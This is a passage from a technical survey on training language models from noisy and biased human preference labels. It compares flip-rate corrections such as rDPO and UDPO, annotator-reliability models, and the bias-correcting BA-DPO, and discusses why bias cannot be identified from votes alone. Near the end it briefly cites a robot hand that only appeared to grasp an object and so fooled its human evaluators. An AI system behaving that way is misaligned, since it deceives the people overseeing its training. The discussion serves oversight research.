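Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also considered the forward-corrected loss, but objected that its expected value differs from the clean loss. This is true, but the result of Patrini and colleagues shows that its minimum is still in the right place. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrived at essentially the same loss by another route. They call it URM for reward models and UDPO for DPO:

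−log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η)

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − η gives (1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ), the expression inside the forward-corrected loss. The two losses therefore differ only by the constant log(1 + a), which does not affect training.

The next table compares the losses at η = 0.2. The second column shows the preference a model would learn with each loss in the 90% example, given unlimited data. The other columns show how strongly one label pushes Δ upward, in favor of the chosen answer, at different values of Δ.

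| Loss | Learned preference (true value 90%) | Push at Δ = −4 | Push at Δ = 0 | Push at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 64% | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 90% | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| UDPO | 90% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

At Δ = −4, the model assigns a high probability to the label being wrong. rDPO pushes even harder there than DPO and relies on correctly labeled pairs to outweigh the flipped ones. Its push never falls to zero, so if a network memorizes individual pairs, their gaps can keep growing.

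UDPO gives very little weight to labels that contradict a confident model. This protects the model from flipped labels, but if the model has confidently learned a mistake, accurate labels do little to correct it.

### Results with artificial flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task where they could measure the true reward. A small language model completed movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. After they flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs, DPO reached an average score of 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. Smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning, with an average score of 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with backward correction.

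Wang and colleagues compared more methods on two human-labeled datasets, one of helpful dialogue and one of Reddit summaries. They trained models with 3 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on the original labels and on versions with an extra 20% or 40% flipped. GPT-5 then compared the resulting answers with those the model gave before preference training. For the reward models, GPT-5 judged the highest-scoring of 20 answers. The table averages the win rates over both models and both datasets.

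| Method | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77% | 70% | 60% |
| cDPO (smoothing) | 74% | 68% | 60% |
| rDPO (backward) | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| UDPO (forward) | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| Standard reward model | 76% | 72% | 62% |
| Reward model with smoothing | 77% | 71% | 63% |
| Reward model with backward correction | 75% | 73% | 64% |
| URM (forward) | 78% | 76% | 70% |

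cDPO did worse than plain DPO in eight of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and flip rate, even though the team searched for its best setting. Smoothing and backward correction made little difference to reward models on average, while forward correction helped more as the flip rate rose.

It's unclear how much of UDPO's advantage comes from correcting flips. UDPO beat DPO by nearly 10 points on the original labels, which contain an unknown number of errors. IPO, which uses a squared loss and doesn't model flips, also beat DPO on those labels, 81% to 77%. Some of UDPO's improvement may therefore come from a general resistance to overfitting. In a small check with human judges, UDPO led DPO by 5 points, compared with 9 points with GPT-5 as the judge.

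### When some pairs are easier to mislabel

Annotators are more likely to make mistakes on long or difficult answers than on easy ones. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each pair its own flip rate, η_x, and use it in the forward-corrected loss. A logistic regression predicts η_x from the answers' lengths, their implied rewards, and how predictable their text is to the language model. Training alternates between this regression and the policy. If η_x rises above 0.5, the method effectively reverses the label.

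The team tested the method, FA-DPO, on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings. With 40% of the labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO identified the preferred answer in 71% of clean test pairs, compared with 52% for DPO, 54% for cDPO and 48% for rDPO. The difference in generated answer quality was smaller, with win rates of 69.8% for FA-DPO and 64.4% for DPO. rDPO had a lower win rate than DPO at every added flip rate, so a uniform correction can make results worse when errors follow a pattern.

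The experiment's design favored FA-DPO, however. The team flipped the label of every pair whose score from a logistic model passed a threshold, and that model used the same kinds of features as FA-DPO. The team limited FA-DPO to length features so that it wouldn't match the logistic model exactly, but the errors still followed a pattern FA-DPO could learn easily. Without added flips, FA-DPO identified preferred answers more accurately than DPO (73% against 68%), but its win rate was almost the same.

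Its theoretical guarantees also depend on each other. Xu and colleagues show that the policy learns the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the flip rates converge quickly if the policy's preferences are accurate. Neither result guarantees that the method works when the flip rates and the policy's preferences both start out inaccurate.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which compares the label on each answer with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning, rather than estimating a flip rate for every example. It pairs labels with predictions using optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. The matching has to cover only a set fraction of the data, so the method can leave out labels that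 conflict with the predictions for similar answers. The fraction that works best is roughly one minus the error rate, so the developer still needs some idea of how common errors are.

On HelpSteer, a human-rated dataset, with artificial errors added, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, while forward correction reached only 0.080. These tests used ratings of single answers rather than preference pairs. SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels are more consistent with similar examples than wrong ones are. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors look like systematic preferences, and a bias shared by most annotators would produce errors of this kind.

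### How can a developer estimate the flip rate?

One way to estimate error rates is to find examples where the true answer is certain. If everyone would prefer A in some pair, but a well-trained model predicts that 5% of labels favor B, the flip rate must be 5%. Patrini and colleagues use such "perfect examples" to estimate error rates without clean labels. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) similarly estimates them from the lowest probability the model gives to a label anywhere in the data.

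The estimated flip rate is too high if no pair is truly unanimous. Suppose the strongest true preference is 95% and the flip rate is 10%. The most lopsided pair then has an 86% majority, so the method estimates a flip rate of 14%. The method also needs a model that predicts the noisy labels accurately. In tests by Patrini and colleagues, using estimated rather than true error rates lowered accuracy by 0 to 27 points, excluding a harder dataset on which estimation worked poorly.

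Another approach is to try several flip rates and keep the one that works best. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did this with Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and a flip rate of 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Pan and colleagues instead ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 39% of the examples in the Anthropic data, 48% in the SHP dataset, 6% in UltraFeedback, 4% in HelpSteer and 1% in a safety dataset.

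The two figures for the Anthropic data differ by a factor of four, partly because they measure different things. A flagged label may reflect real disagreement rather than a mistake. If people split 60:40 on a pair, a tool designed for pairs with one right answer may flag all the labels from the 40%.

Agreement between annotators doesn't distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference either. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers could mean that true preferences were unanimous and each labeler made a mistake 16% of the time. It could equally mean that nobody made a mistake and people's real preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair. A correction is called for only in the first case.

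### Is it safe to overestimate the flip rate?

The flip rate is hard to estimate, but Wang and colleagues state that their loss still reaches the right solution when the assumed rate is higher than the true one. For practical use, they recommend a rescaled version of the loss with a = 0.8, which is equivalent to assuming that 44% of labels are wrong.

Their proof assumes that every true preference is all-or-nothing. Under that assumption the ideal reward gap is infinite, so an excessive correction has nothing to exaggerate. It doesn't hold for preferences on which people really differ. If q is the share of labels favoring A and η̂ is the assumed flip rate, the corrected preference is

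(q − η̂) / (1 − 2η̂)

Suppose people really split 70:30 on a pair of responses and there are no labeling errors. A correction that assumes a 20% flip rate would estimate that (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 83%, prefer the more popular response. This nearly doubles the reward gap, from 0.85 to 1.61. For this pair, the effect on the policy is similar to nearly halving β.

At an assumed rate of 40%, the formula gives (0.7 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. No finite reward gap minimizes the loss, so training widens the gap for as long as it runs. At the recommended setting of a = 0.8, this happens whenever the majority exceeds 55.6%. Training then pushes the model toward certainty on a 56:44 split, just as it does on a unanimous vote.

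This is compatible with the good experimental results. Wang and colleagues also prove that their loss favors the majority's choice, and a policy that reliably gives the more popular answer can score well in win-rate tests. These tests don't measure whether the model has learned how strong each preference is. Overestimating the flip rate may therefore be acceptable when questions have one right answer, but it erases real disagreement when they don't.

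### Why a uniform correction strengthens a bias with a direction

Random flips move every vote share toward 50%, so undoing them moves every share away from 50%. This also amplifies any bias that annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers. Suppose two answers are equally good but 73% of annotators choose the longer one. A correction with η = 0.2 raises that share to 88% and doubles the unwanted reward gap from 1.0 to 2.0. At high settings, even a small bias can make the gap grow without limit. The threshold for this is a 55.6% share at a = 0.8. The longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, which would be just above that threshold if length bias alone produced the figure for equally good answers.

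Varying the flip rate between pairs doesn't correct a bias toward longer answers. FA-DPO's length features include how much the two answers differ in length, but not which one is longer. At any flip rate, it predicts that equally good answers will split the votes evenly, so it treats any lean toward the longer one as a real preference.

A flip model can remove a directional bias if it has a separate error rate for each direction, as the general method of Patrini and colleagues allows. Suppose annotators who prefer the shorter answer mark the longer one 30% of the time, and those who prefer the longer answer never make the opposite mistake. If annotators' true preferences are evenly split, the longer answer receives 65% of the labels. Correcting with both rates recovers its true share, (0.65 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 50%, while correcting with a single average rate of 15% gives 71%. But the developer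 has to know both rates, and the longer answer would also receive 65% of the labels if 65% of annotators truly preferred it and none made mistakes.

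## Can a bias that annotators share be estimated and removed?

When several annotators judge the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is from their disagreements, even without knowing the right answers. A bias they all share is harder to find because it produces agreement. The developer can remove much of it by adding a term for the bias to the annotator model, but must first decide which attribute the bias favors.

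### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records. Their model gives each observer a table, now called a confusion matrix, of the probability of each recorded answer given each possible true answer. For preference pairs, the model lets each annotator have a separate flip rate in each direction.

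The fitting method, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between two steps. It uses the current error rates to estimate the probability of each true answer, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a simpler "one-coin" version in which an annotator's error rate doesn't depend on the true answer. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is

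(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 80%

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the full model to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. They relabeled each pair with its most probable true preference, dropped probable ties, and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29%. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 46.6% of comparisons, compared with 43.7% after ordinary DPO. A Qwen model did slightly worse with the new method than with ordinary DPO, winning 77.1% compared with 78.2%. Most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

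*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also estimates each annotator's reliability, but uses the policy's predictions as evidence. If an annotator is right 80% of the time and picks an answer that the policy gives only a 30% chance of being better, the label has a 63% chance of being right, and training treats it as 63% correct. The method raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by up to 7 percentage points. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reliabilities, but only if the policy's preferences are already accurate.

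Both methods can miss a bias that most annotators share. If most people choose the longer of two equally good answers, their agreement makes the longer one look better and makes annotators who ignore length look unreliable. Annotators who share the bias will also look more reliable when judged by a policy that has learned it.

### Annotators with different expertise

Other models assume that annotators differ in how well they can judge an answer. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), each annotator has a rationality parameter κ that the developer knows in advance, and an algorithm chooses both the next question and who answers it. When two answers differ in reward by 1.0, lowering κ from 2 to 0.5 cuts the rate of correct choices from 88% to 62%. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) also lets κ vary by question, because someone may judge one subject well and another badly. The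 algorithm then has to learn how reliable each annotator is on each subject.

Low expertise can look like an unusual preference, so *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which treats clinicians' decisions to override medical software as feedback, models competence separately from preference. But its competence parameter, κ, cannot represent a shared preference for longer answers, whatever value it takes for each annotator and question.

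Filtering out unreliable annotators can also change the values reflected in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful AI outputs are. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it during recruitment. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

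### Annotators who use a rating scale differently

Some datasets contain numerical ratings, and one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts a reward model's output for each rater:

predicted rating = slope × reward + offset

A rater who scores everything generously has a high offset, and one who spreads scores widely has a steep slope. Most raters give too few ratings to estimate either number well, so PEBS moves each estimate toward the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of the estimate. If a rater's estimated slope is 20, the average is 10, τ² is 4 and V is 12, the weight is 0.25 and the adjusted slope is 12.5.

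Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries. The typical prediction error fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Fitting each rater separately, without moving the estimates toward the average, reduced the error by 7.0%. PEBS needed about five ratings per person to beat a single calibration for everyone, and it made predictions worse for 28% of raters.

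Most of the gain came from the offsets, which cancel when the same person compares two answers. A positive slope doesn't change which answer scores higher either, so the reward model still ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly. On MultiPref, where judgments are ordered categories rather than continuous ratings, the error fell by only 0.5%. PEBS also leaves shared biases in place because it adjusts raters toward an average that contains them.

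### Giving the bias its own term

Ferrara and colleagues start from BARP, a 2024 method for ranking items from pairwise comparisons. BARP gives annotator k a bias θ_k toward items with a chosen attribute:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k · (g(A) − g(B)))

Here g is 1 if an item has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose A is worse than B by 0.5, but only A has the attribute. An unbiased annotator chooses A σ(−0.5) = 38% of the time, while an annotator with a bias of 1.0 chooses it σ(−0.5 + 1.0) = 62% of the time. If both items have the attribute, or neither does, the bias cancels and the vote depends only on quality.

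One test of BARP used photographs of people of known age. Crowdworkers had judged which of two people was older, and BARP estimated each worker's tendency to see men as older or younger than women, without using the real ages. The estimates predicted the workers' mistakes on pairs of a man and a woman, but not on pairs of the same gender. This is good evidence that BARP can detect individual biases, but weaker evidence that it can detect shared ones, because the average bias in this group was close to zero.

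### How BA-DPO keeps the bias out of the policy

BA-DPO adds BARP's bias term to DPO. The bias is simply added to the reward and doesn't involve Z(x), so Z(x) still cancels as it does in ordinary DPO. The loss becomes

−log σ(Δ + θ_k · (g(chosen) − g(rejected)))

As before, Δ is the policy's implied reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Training fits the policy and the biases together, and the developer then keeps only the policy. Setting every θ_k to zero gives ordinary DPO.

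The bias term changes how strongly each label pushes the policy toward the chosen answer. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, DPO gives every label a weight of 0.50. With a bias of 1.0, the weights in BA-DPO are

- 0.27 if only the chosen answer has the attribute
- 0.50 if both answers have it or neither does
- 0.73 if only the rejected answer has it

Suppose the two answers are equally good and 73% of annotators choose the one with the attribute. Their labels push the policy toward the attribute with a force of 0.73 × 0.27, and the other annotators' labels push it away with a force of 0.27 × 0.73, so the policy doesn't move. DPO would instead widen the gap between the two answers until it reached 1.0.

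The simplest version, pooled BA-DPO, uses one bias for all annotators and doesn't require records of who gave each label. A second version uses a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. A third gives each annotator a free parameter, as BARP does.

### Results with planted and real biases

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on a bias of known size by adding signatures to answers from UltraFeedback. The first names came from published lists of names typical of women or men and of Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then chose between the answers. Their average bias was about 1.0 toward women's names and similar toward Black-coded names, though 20 of them favored white-coded names on average.

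The second experiment used MultiPref's real annotators and treated length as the bias. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. One answer was long in 59% of the judgments, and it won 73% of those.

The table shows the results for models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. It includes Group-DRO, which gives more weight to the annotator groups whose labels the policy currently fits worst. Each percentage is the probability that the policy signs with a name of the given type.

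| Measure | Before preference training | DPO | BA-DPO, pooled | BA-DPO, average plus deviations | Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names, 0.5B | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 92.7% |
| Women's names, 8B | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 49.1% | 94.5% |
| Black-coded names, 0.5B | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% | 59.5% | 94.1% |
| Black-coded names, 8B | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% | 55.2% | 90.4% |
| Answer length in tokens, 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 341 | 335 | 390 |
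| Answer length in tokens, 8B | 310 | 378 | 344 | 347 | 381 |

BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift toward the favored names. With signatures stripped out, a separate reward model scored its answers about as highly as DPO's. Its policy also stayed closer to the reference policy, with about two-thirds of DPO's KL divergence. A third model, with 7 billion parameters, gave similar results. However, the simulated annotators followed exactly the formula that BA-DPO assumes, so this test was easier than one with real annotators would be.

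On MultiPref, BA-DPO removed 45 to 51% of the length that DPO added. The bias would be 0.99 if it explained every win by a longer answer. The pooled version learned a bias of about 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one, leaving the rest of the preference for the policy to learn.

Because some of the added length may be useful, Ferrara and colleagues also tested for remaining bias by checking how well each policy's implied rewards predicted annotators' choices on new pairs. In one set of runs with the smaller model, DPO was right 64% of the time when the answers differed greatly in length and 52% otherwise. With pooled BA-DPO, the figures were 53% and 52%. The advantage from length had almost disappeared, but accuracy was now barely better than guessing in both cases. This small policy had apparently learned little about the annotators' choices beyond their preference for length.

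For the larger model, pooled BA-DPO reduced the difference in accuracy from 9.5 percentage points to 3.4, so some of the bias probably remained. It is also unclear whether the correction made the answers worse. The reward model used for evaluation scored DPO's answers somewhat higher, but its scores also rose with answer length.

A bias in the labels doesn't always lead to a large change in the policy. MultiPref's annotators favored answers with Markdown formatting about as strongly as they favored longer answers. Yet DPO raised the smaller model's Markdown use only from 58% to 62%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

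### Why one bias parameter was enough

The pooled version did about as well as the version with individual deviations because the policy receives no information about who gave each label. Its answers can reflect a preference that annotators share, but not one that depends on who the annotator is. Training therefore needs to estimate only the shared part of the bias to correct the policy.

The deviations are still useful for studying the annotators. In the experiment with names, the estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. For the 20 annotators who leaned against Black-coded names, individual biases let the smaller model predict 69% of new votes between a Black-coded and a white-coded name, compared with 50% for a single pooled bias.

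Using annotators' identities can make the correction worse if each person has an entirely separate parameter. On MultiPref, this version removed only 17% of the added length. Assigning the labels to random annotators removed almost as much, 16%, so the problem wasn't the quality of the identity information. Training updates a shared average on every relevant label but updates a separate parameter only on that annotator's labels, so with separate parameters the average estimated bias rises too slowly.

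A pooled bias estimate can understate the average bias when annotators disagree. If half the annotators have a bias of 3 and half have a bias of −1, the average is 1.0. But when two answers are equally good, only 61% of votes go to the one with the attribute, which corresponds to a bias of 0.45. Ferrara and colleagues use this effect to explain why pooled BA-DPO removed less of the smaller model's shift toward Black-coded names (81%) than of its shift toward women's names (89%).

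### Why reweighting annotators barely helped

Group-DRO removed only 4 to 18% of the shift toward the favored names, and it made answers slightly longer on MultiPref. It can change which groups of annotators have the most influence, but this does little when all the groups lean the same way. It worked somewhat better for race than for gender, probably because one group leaned against Black-coded names on average and could offset the others.

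Ferrara and colleagues also tried EM-DPO, which sorts annotators into types and trains a policy for each. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into a single type, and the combined policy still gave women's names a probability of 92%. Such methods model disagreement between annotators, so they can do little to correct a bias that annotators share.

### The developer has to name the attribute

BA-DPO corrects only the biases that the developer specifies. In one run on the names data, Ferrara and colleagues specified the gender bias but not the racial one. The probability of a Black-coded name stayed at 98.6%, the same as with DPO. Leaving the racial bias uncorrected also weakened the gender correction, which removed 28% of the shift instead of about 90%, because the policy concentrated on Black women's names.

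The developer also needs a way to measure the attribute in each answer. Counting words or detecting Markdown is easy. Correcting for sycophancy would require a classifier that can tell when an answer wrongly agrees with the user, and the classifier's mistakes would affect the estimated bias.

Estimating individual biases requires a record of who gave each label, which few public datasets include. For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues had to use each judgment's position in the list in place of the annotator's identity. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating both annotator identifiers and estimates of individual bias as personal data. Pooled BA-DPO needs neither, so it is easier to use on existing data.

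By default, the method aims to keep the attribute as common as it was in the reference policy, so it doesn't remove a bias that was already there. How close it gets also depends on the training settings. In one test on the names data, BA-DPO removed 93% of the shift for gender and 84% for race, but 72% and 55% when the policy's learning rate was quadrupled. The estimated gender bias was almost the same in both runs, but the faster policy had learned more of the preference before the bias term could account for it. Ferrara and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the votes alone how much of a shared preference is bias and how much is quality, so the way training divides it depends on the starting point and the relative learning speeds.

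## Can preference data distinguish an error from a real preference?

Preference data can show how strongly annotators favor an attribute, but not how much of that preference is a mistake. Collecting more votes or finding a model that predicts them better doesn't help. To separate the mistake from the real preference, a developer needs information from outside the votes or an assumption about when people judge well.

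### What the votes leave open

Suppose pairs of answers differ only in length, and annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time. In the additive model behind BA-DPO, the version of DPO with a bias term,

P(longer answer preferred) = σ(v + b)

Here v is the real value of the extra length and b is the annotators' bias toward it. The votes show that v + b is 1.0, but any split between the two fits the votes equally well. Statisticians call v and b "not identifiable", which means that no amount of this kind of data could determine their values.

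The next table shows four of the possible splits. Its last column assumes that the developer trains the policy on v alone, with β = 0.1, and that the reference policy produces the longer and shorter answers equally often.

| Value of length (v) | Bias toward length (b) | Votes for the longer answer | Policy's rate of longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 99.3% |
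| 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 0.7% |

In the last row, annotators prefer longer answers even though the extra length makes them worse. Treating half of that preference as bias barely changes the policy, because strong optimization turns the remaining 0.5 into odds of about 148 to 1 in favor of the longer answer.

Adding pairs that differ in quality doesn't separate v from b either. If annotators split evenly between a long answer and a short one whose content is better by 1.0, the extra length made up for the worse content, but this could be because the length was useful or because the annotators were biased.

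Ferrara and colleagues prove a general version of this for BA-DPO. Take any rewards and biases that fit the votes as well as possible. For any number c, the following changes leave every predicted vote the same:

new reward = old reward + c · g

new bias of each annotator = old bias − c

As before, g is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it. These are the only changes that fit the votes equally well, apart from reward shifts that are the same for both answers in a pair, which ordinary DPO can't detect either. The votes therefore determine the differences between annotators' biases but not their common level.

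Suppose three annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 50%, 73% and 88% of the time. Their biases could be 0, 1.0 and 2.0 if length is worth nothing, or −1.0, 0 and 1.0 if length is worth 1.0. The 50% annotator is the only unbiased one in the first case but unfairly penalizes long answers in the second.

Even the differences between annotators can be identified only if the comparisons they judge overlap. If one person judged only padded long answers and another judged only long answers with useful examples, their votes could differ because of the answers rather than the annotators. The theorem requires a chain of shared comparisons linking all the annotators, and the answers in those comparisons must differ in the attribute. Random assignment usually provides this.

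If the additive formula is correct, the missing information is one number per attribute. A developer can choose that number indirectly by picking a target rate for the attribute, such as 50%, and searching for the value of c that produces it. Otherwise, the training settings determine the number, as they did for length on MultiPref.

### Why better predictions and simpler explanations don't help

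Researchers who tried to infer people's goals from their actions had already met a broader form of this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the rewards into behavior and contains all the person's biases. They point out that any reward function can explain any behavior, because a planner can ignore the rewards and produce the observed actions. Without further assumptions, a system that acts on an inferred reward could do very badly, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behavior makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

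Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed set of habits.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and does so perfectly.
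- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and fails every time.

They also show that reversing a plausible planner and its rewards produces an explanation of similar complexity. The preference formula σ(κ(r(A) − r(B))) allows the same reversal, because changing κ from 1 to −1 and flipping the sign of every reward leaves each predicted vote unchanged. Standard RLHF avoids this by taking κ to be positive, so it already assumes that people usually choose what they prefer.

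These results depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. The claim that a sensible account of human biases must be more complex is also a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that the account would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. For example, it would have to capture why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that humans share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number of them would be enough.

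The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation. Even then, finding out what the person wants would be an unsolved problem. A perfect prediction of human behavior includes the mistakes, so a system that follows it can imitate people but not improve on them. To do better, the system needs a model of which behavior is mistaken, and Christiano calls that model "the main affair". He thinks simple error models can work in narrow tasks, such as driving between two places, but probably not in designing a city or running a company.

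This makes it hard to evaluate a correction by its accuracy on new preference labels. Every row of the table above predicts the same votes if the test includes the bias term. If the test uses only the reward, the first row does best because its reward includes the whole preference for length. Correctly removing bias can therefore lower a reward model's measured accuracy.

### Learning the bias from examples

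Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases if it started with a few assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving through small mazes with rewards in some squares. Some were short-sighted or misjudged risks, and half of the 12 kinds also chose their moves with random noise. The network had to infer the rewards from 8,000 examples of behavior.

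All the methods assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. One method also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the examples, so it could learn the biases from those and apply them to the other 1,000. Another started with a model of a rational person and adjusted it to fit the behavior. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards.

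| Method | Average over 12 kinds of people | Rational person | Rational person with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network that learns biases from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network that starts rational, then learns biases | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Network that learns biases with no rational start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
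| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 72% | 98% | 9% |

The learned models did better on average than the fixed assumptions, but only when they were given known rewards or a rational starting point. Without either, the network recovered almost nothing of what people wanted, yet it was better at predicting what they would do. For the rational person, it predicted 72% of moves in mazes with new walls, compared with 64% for the network with a rational start. This illustrates Christiano's argument, since the model that predicted behavior best had learned the least useful rewards.

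Shah and colleagues were cautious about how useful their method would be in practice. For the rational person, an exact calculation with the right assumptions reached 98%, and replacing it with a network reduced performance by more than learning the biases usually improved it. But the same calculation reached only 9% when the person's choices were noisy, so its advantage depended on knowing how the person behaved. The tests also used simulated people in simple mazes, and real annotators may have different biases in different tasks.

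### How accurate does the model of the annotator need to be?

A known bias can make behavior more informative than perfect rationality would. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small decision problems. For seven of them, at some strength of the bias, an observer who knew about it could infer rewards more accurately than from a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

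Ordinary noise has a similar effect on preference pairs. Perfectly consistent annotators would choose the better answer every time, whether it was better by 0.1 or by 5.0. Annotators with κ = 1 choose it 52% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so their votes also show how much better it is.

The benefit depends on modeling the irrationality correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than the observer's initial guess. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias greatly improved the inferred rewards, even if the assumed strength was wrong.

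The length example shows a simple version of this rule. If the true bias is 1.0, assuming a bias of 0.5 or 1.5 leaves an error of 0.5 in the reward, half as large as the error from ignoring the bias. Compared with making no correction, assuming any bias between 0 and 2.0 reduces the error, and assuming a larger one increases it. Knowing the direction of a bias therefore helps only if the developer also has a rough upper limit on its size.

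In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, for problems with continuous actions, a human model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behavior in every situation and still produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a contrived person who behaves unusually at exactly the actions in the dataset, so they consider this case unlikely in practice.

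They also prove a more encouraging result for models in which the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that the likelihood has a single, clearly curved peak. If s is the minimum curvature, then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/s) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

In the 73% example, suppose length has no value and the developer's model ignores the bias. The divergence between the real 73:27 votes and the predicted 50:50 votes is about 0.11. If the possible rewards range from 0 to 1, s is about 0.20 and the limit is about 1.1, close to the actual squared error of 1.0. A model that looks only slightly wrong can therefore get the reward wrong by enough to change a policy completely when β is small.

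Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with grid mazes and Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. In one test, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. As the team changed its model of the players from near-perfect play toward how they actually played, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily.

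This supports work on better human models, but a developer can't use it to determine which model is better. The theorem assumes that the reward is identifiable, and it compares the person with the model at the true reward. In the game, the researchers knew where the landing pad was. In the length example, the true reward is unknown, and a model that assumes no bias can match the votes perfectly by giving length a value of 1.0.

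### When annotators misjudge what they are seeing

A preference for longer answers could also come from mistaken beliefs about which answers are correct, even when the annotators' values are sound. Suppose annotators don't care about length but can't check the facts, and they think the longer answer has an 80% chance of being correct and the shorter one 30%. If they value correctness at 2.0, the perceived difference in value is (0.8 − 0.3) × 2.0 = 1.0, and 73% of them choose the longer answer.

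Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting feedback to what the evaluator thought had happened. In the case of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, the training system should learn that people value grasping. In their model, an evaluator scores behavior by adding up its features:

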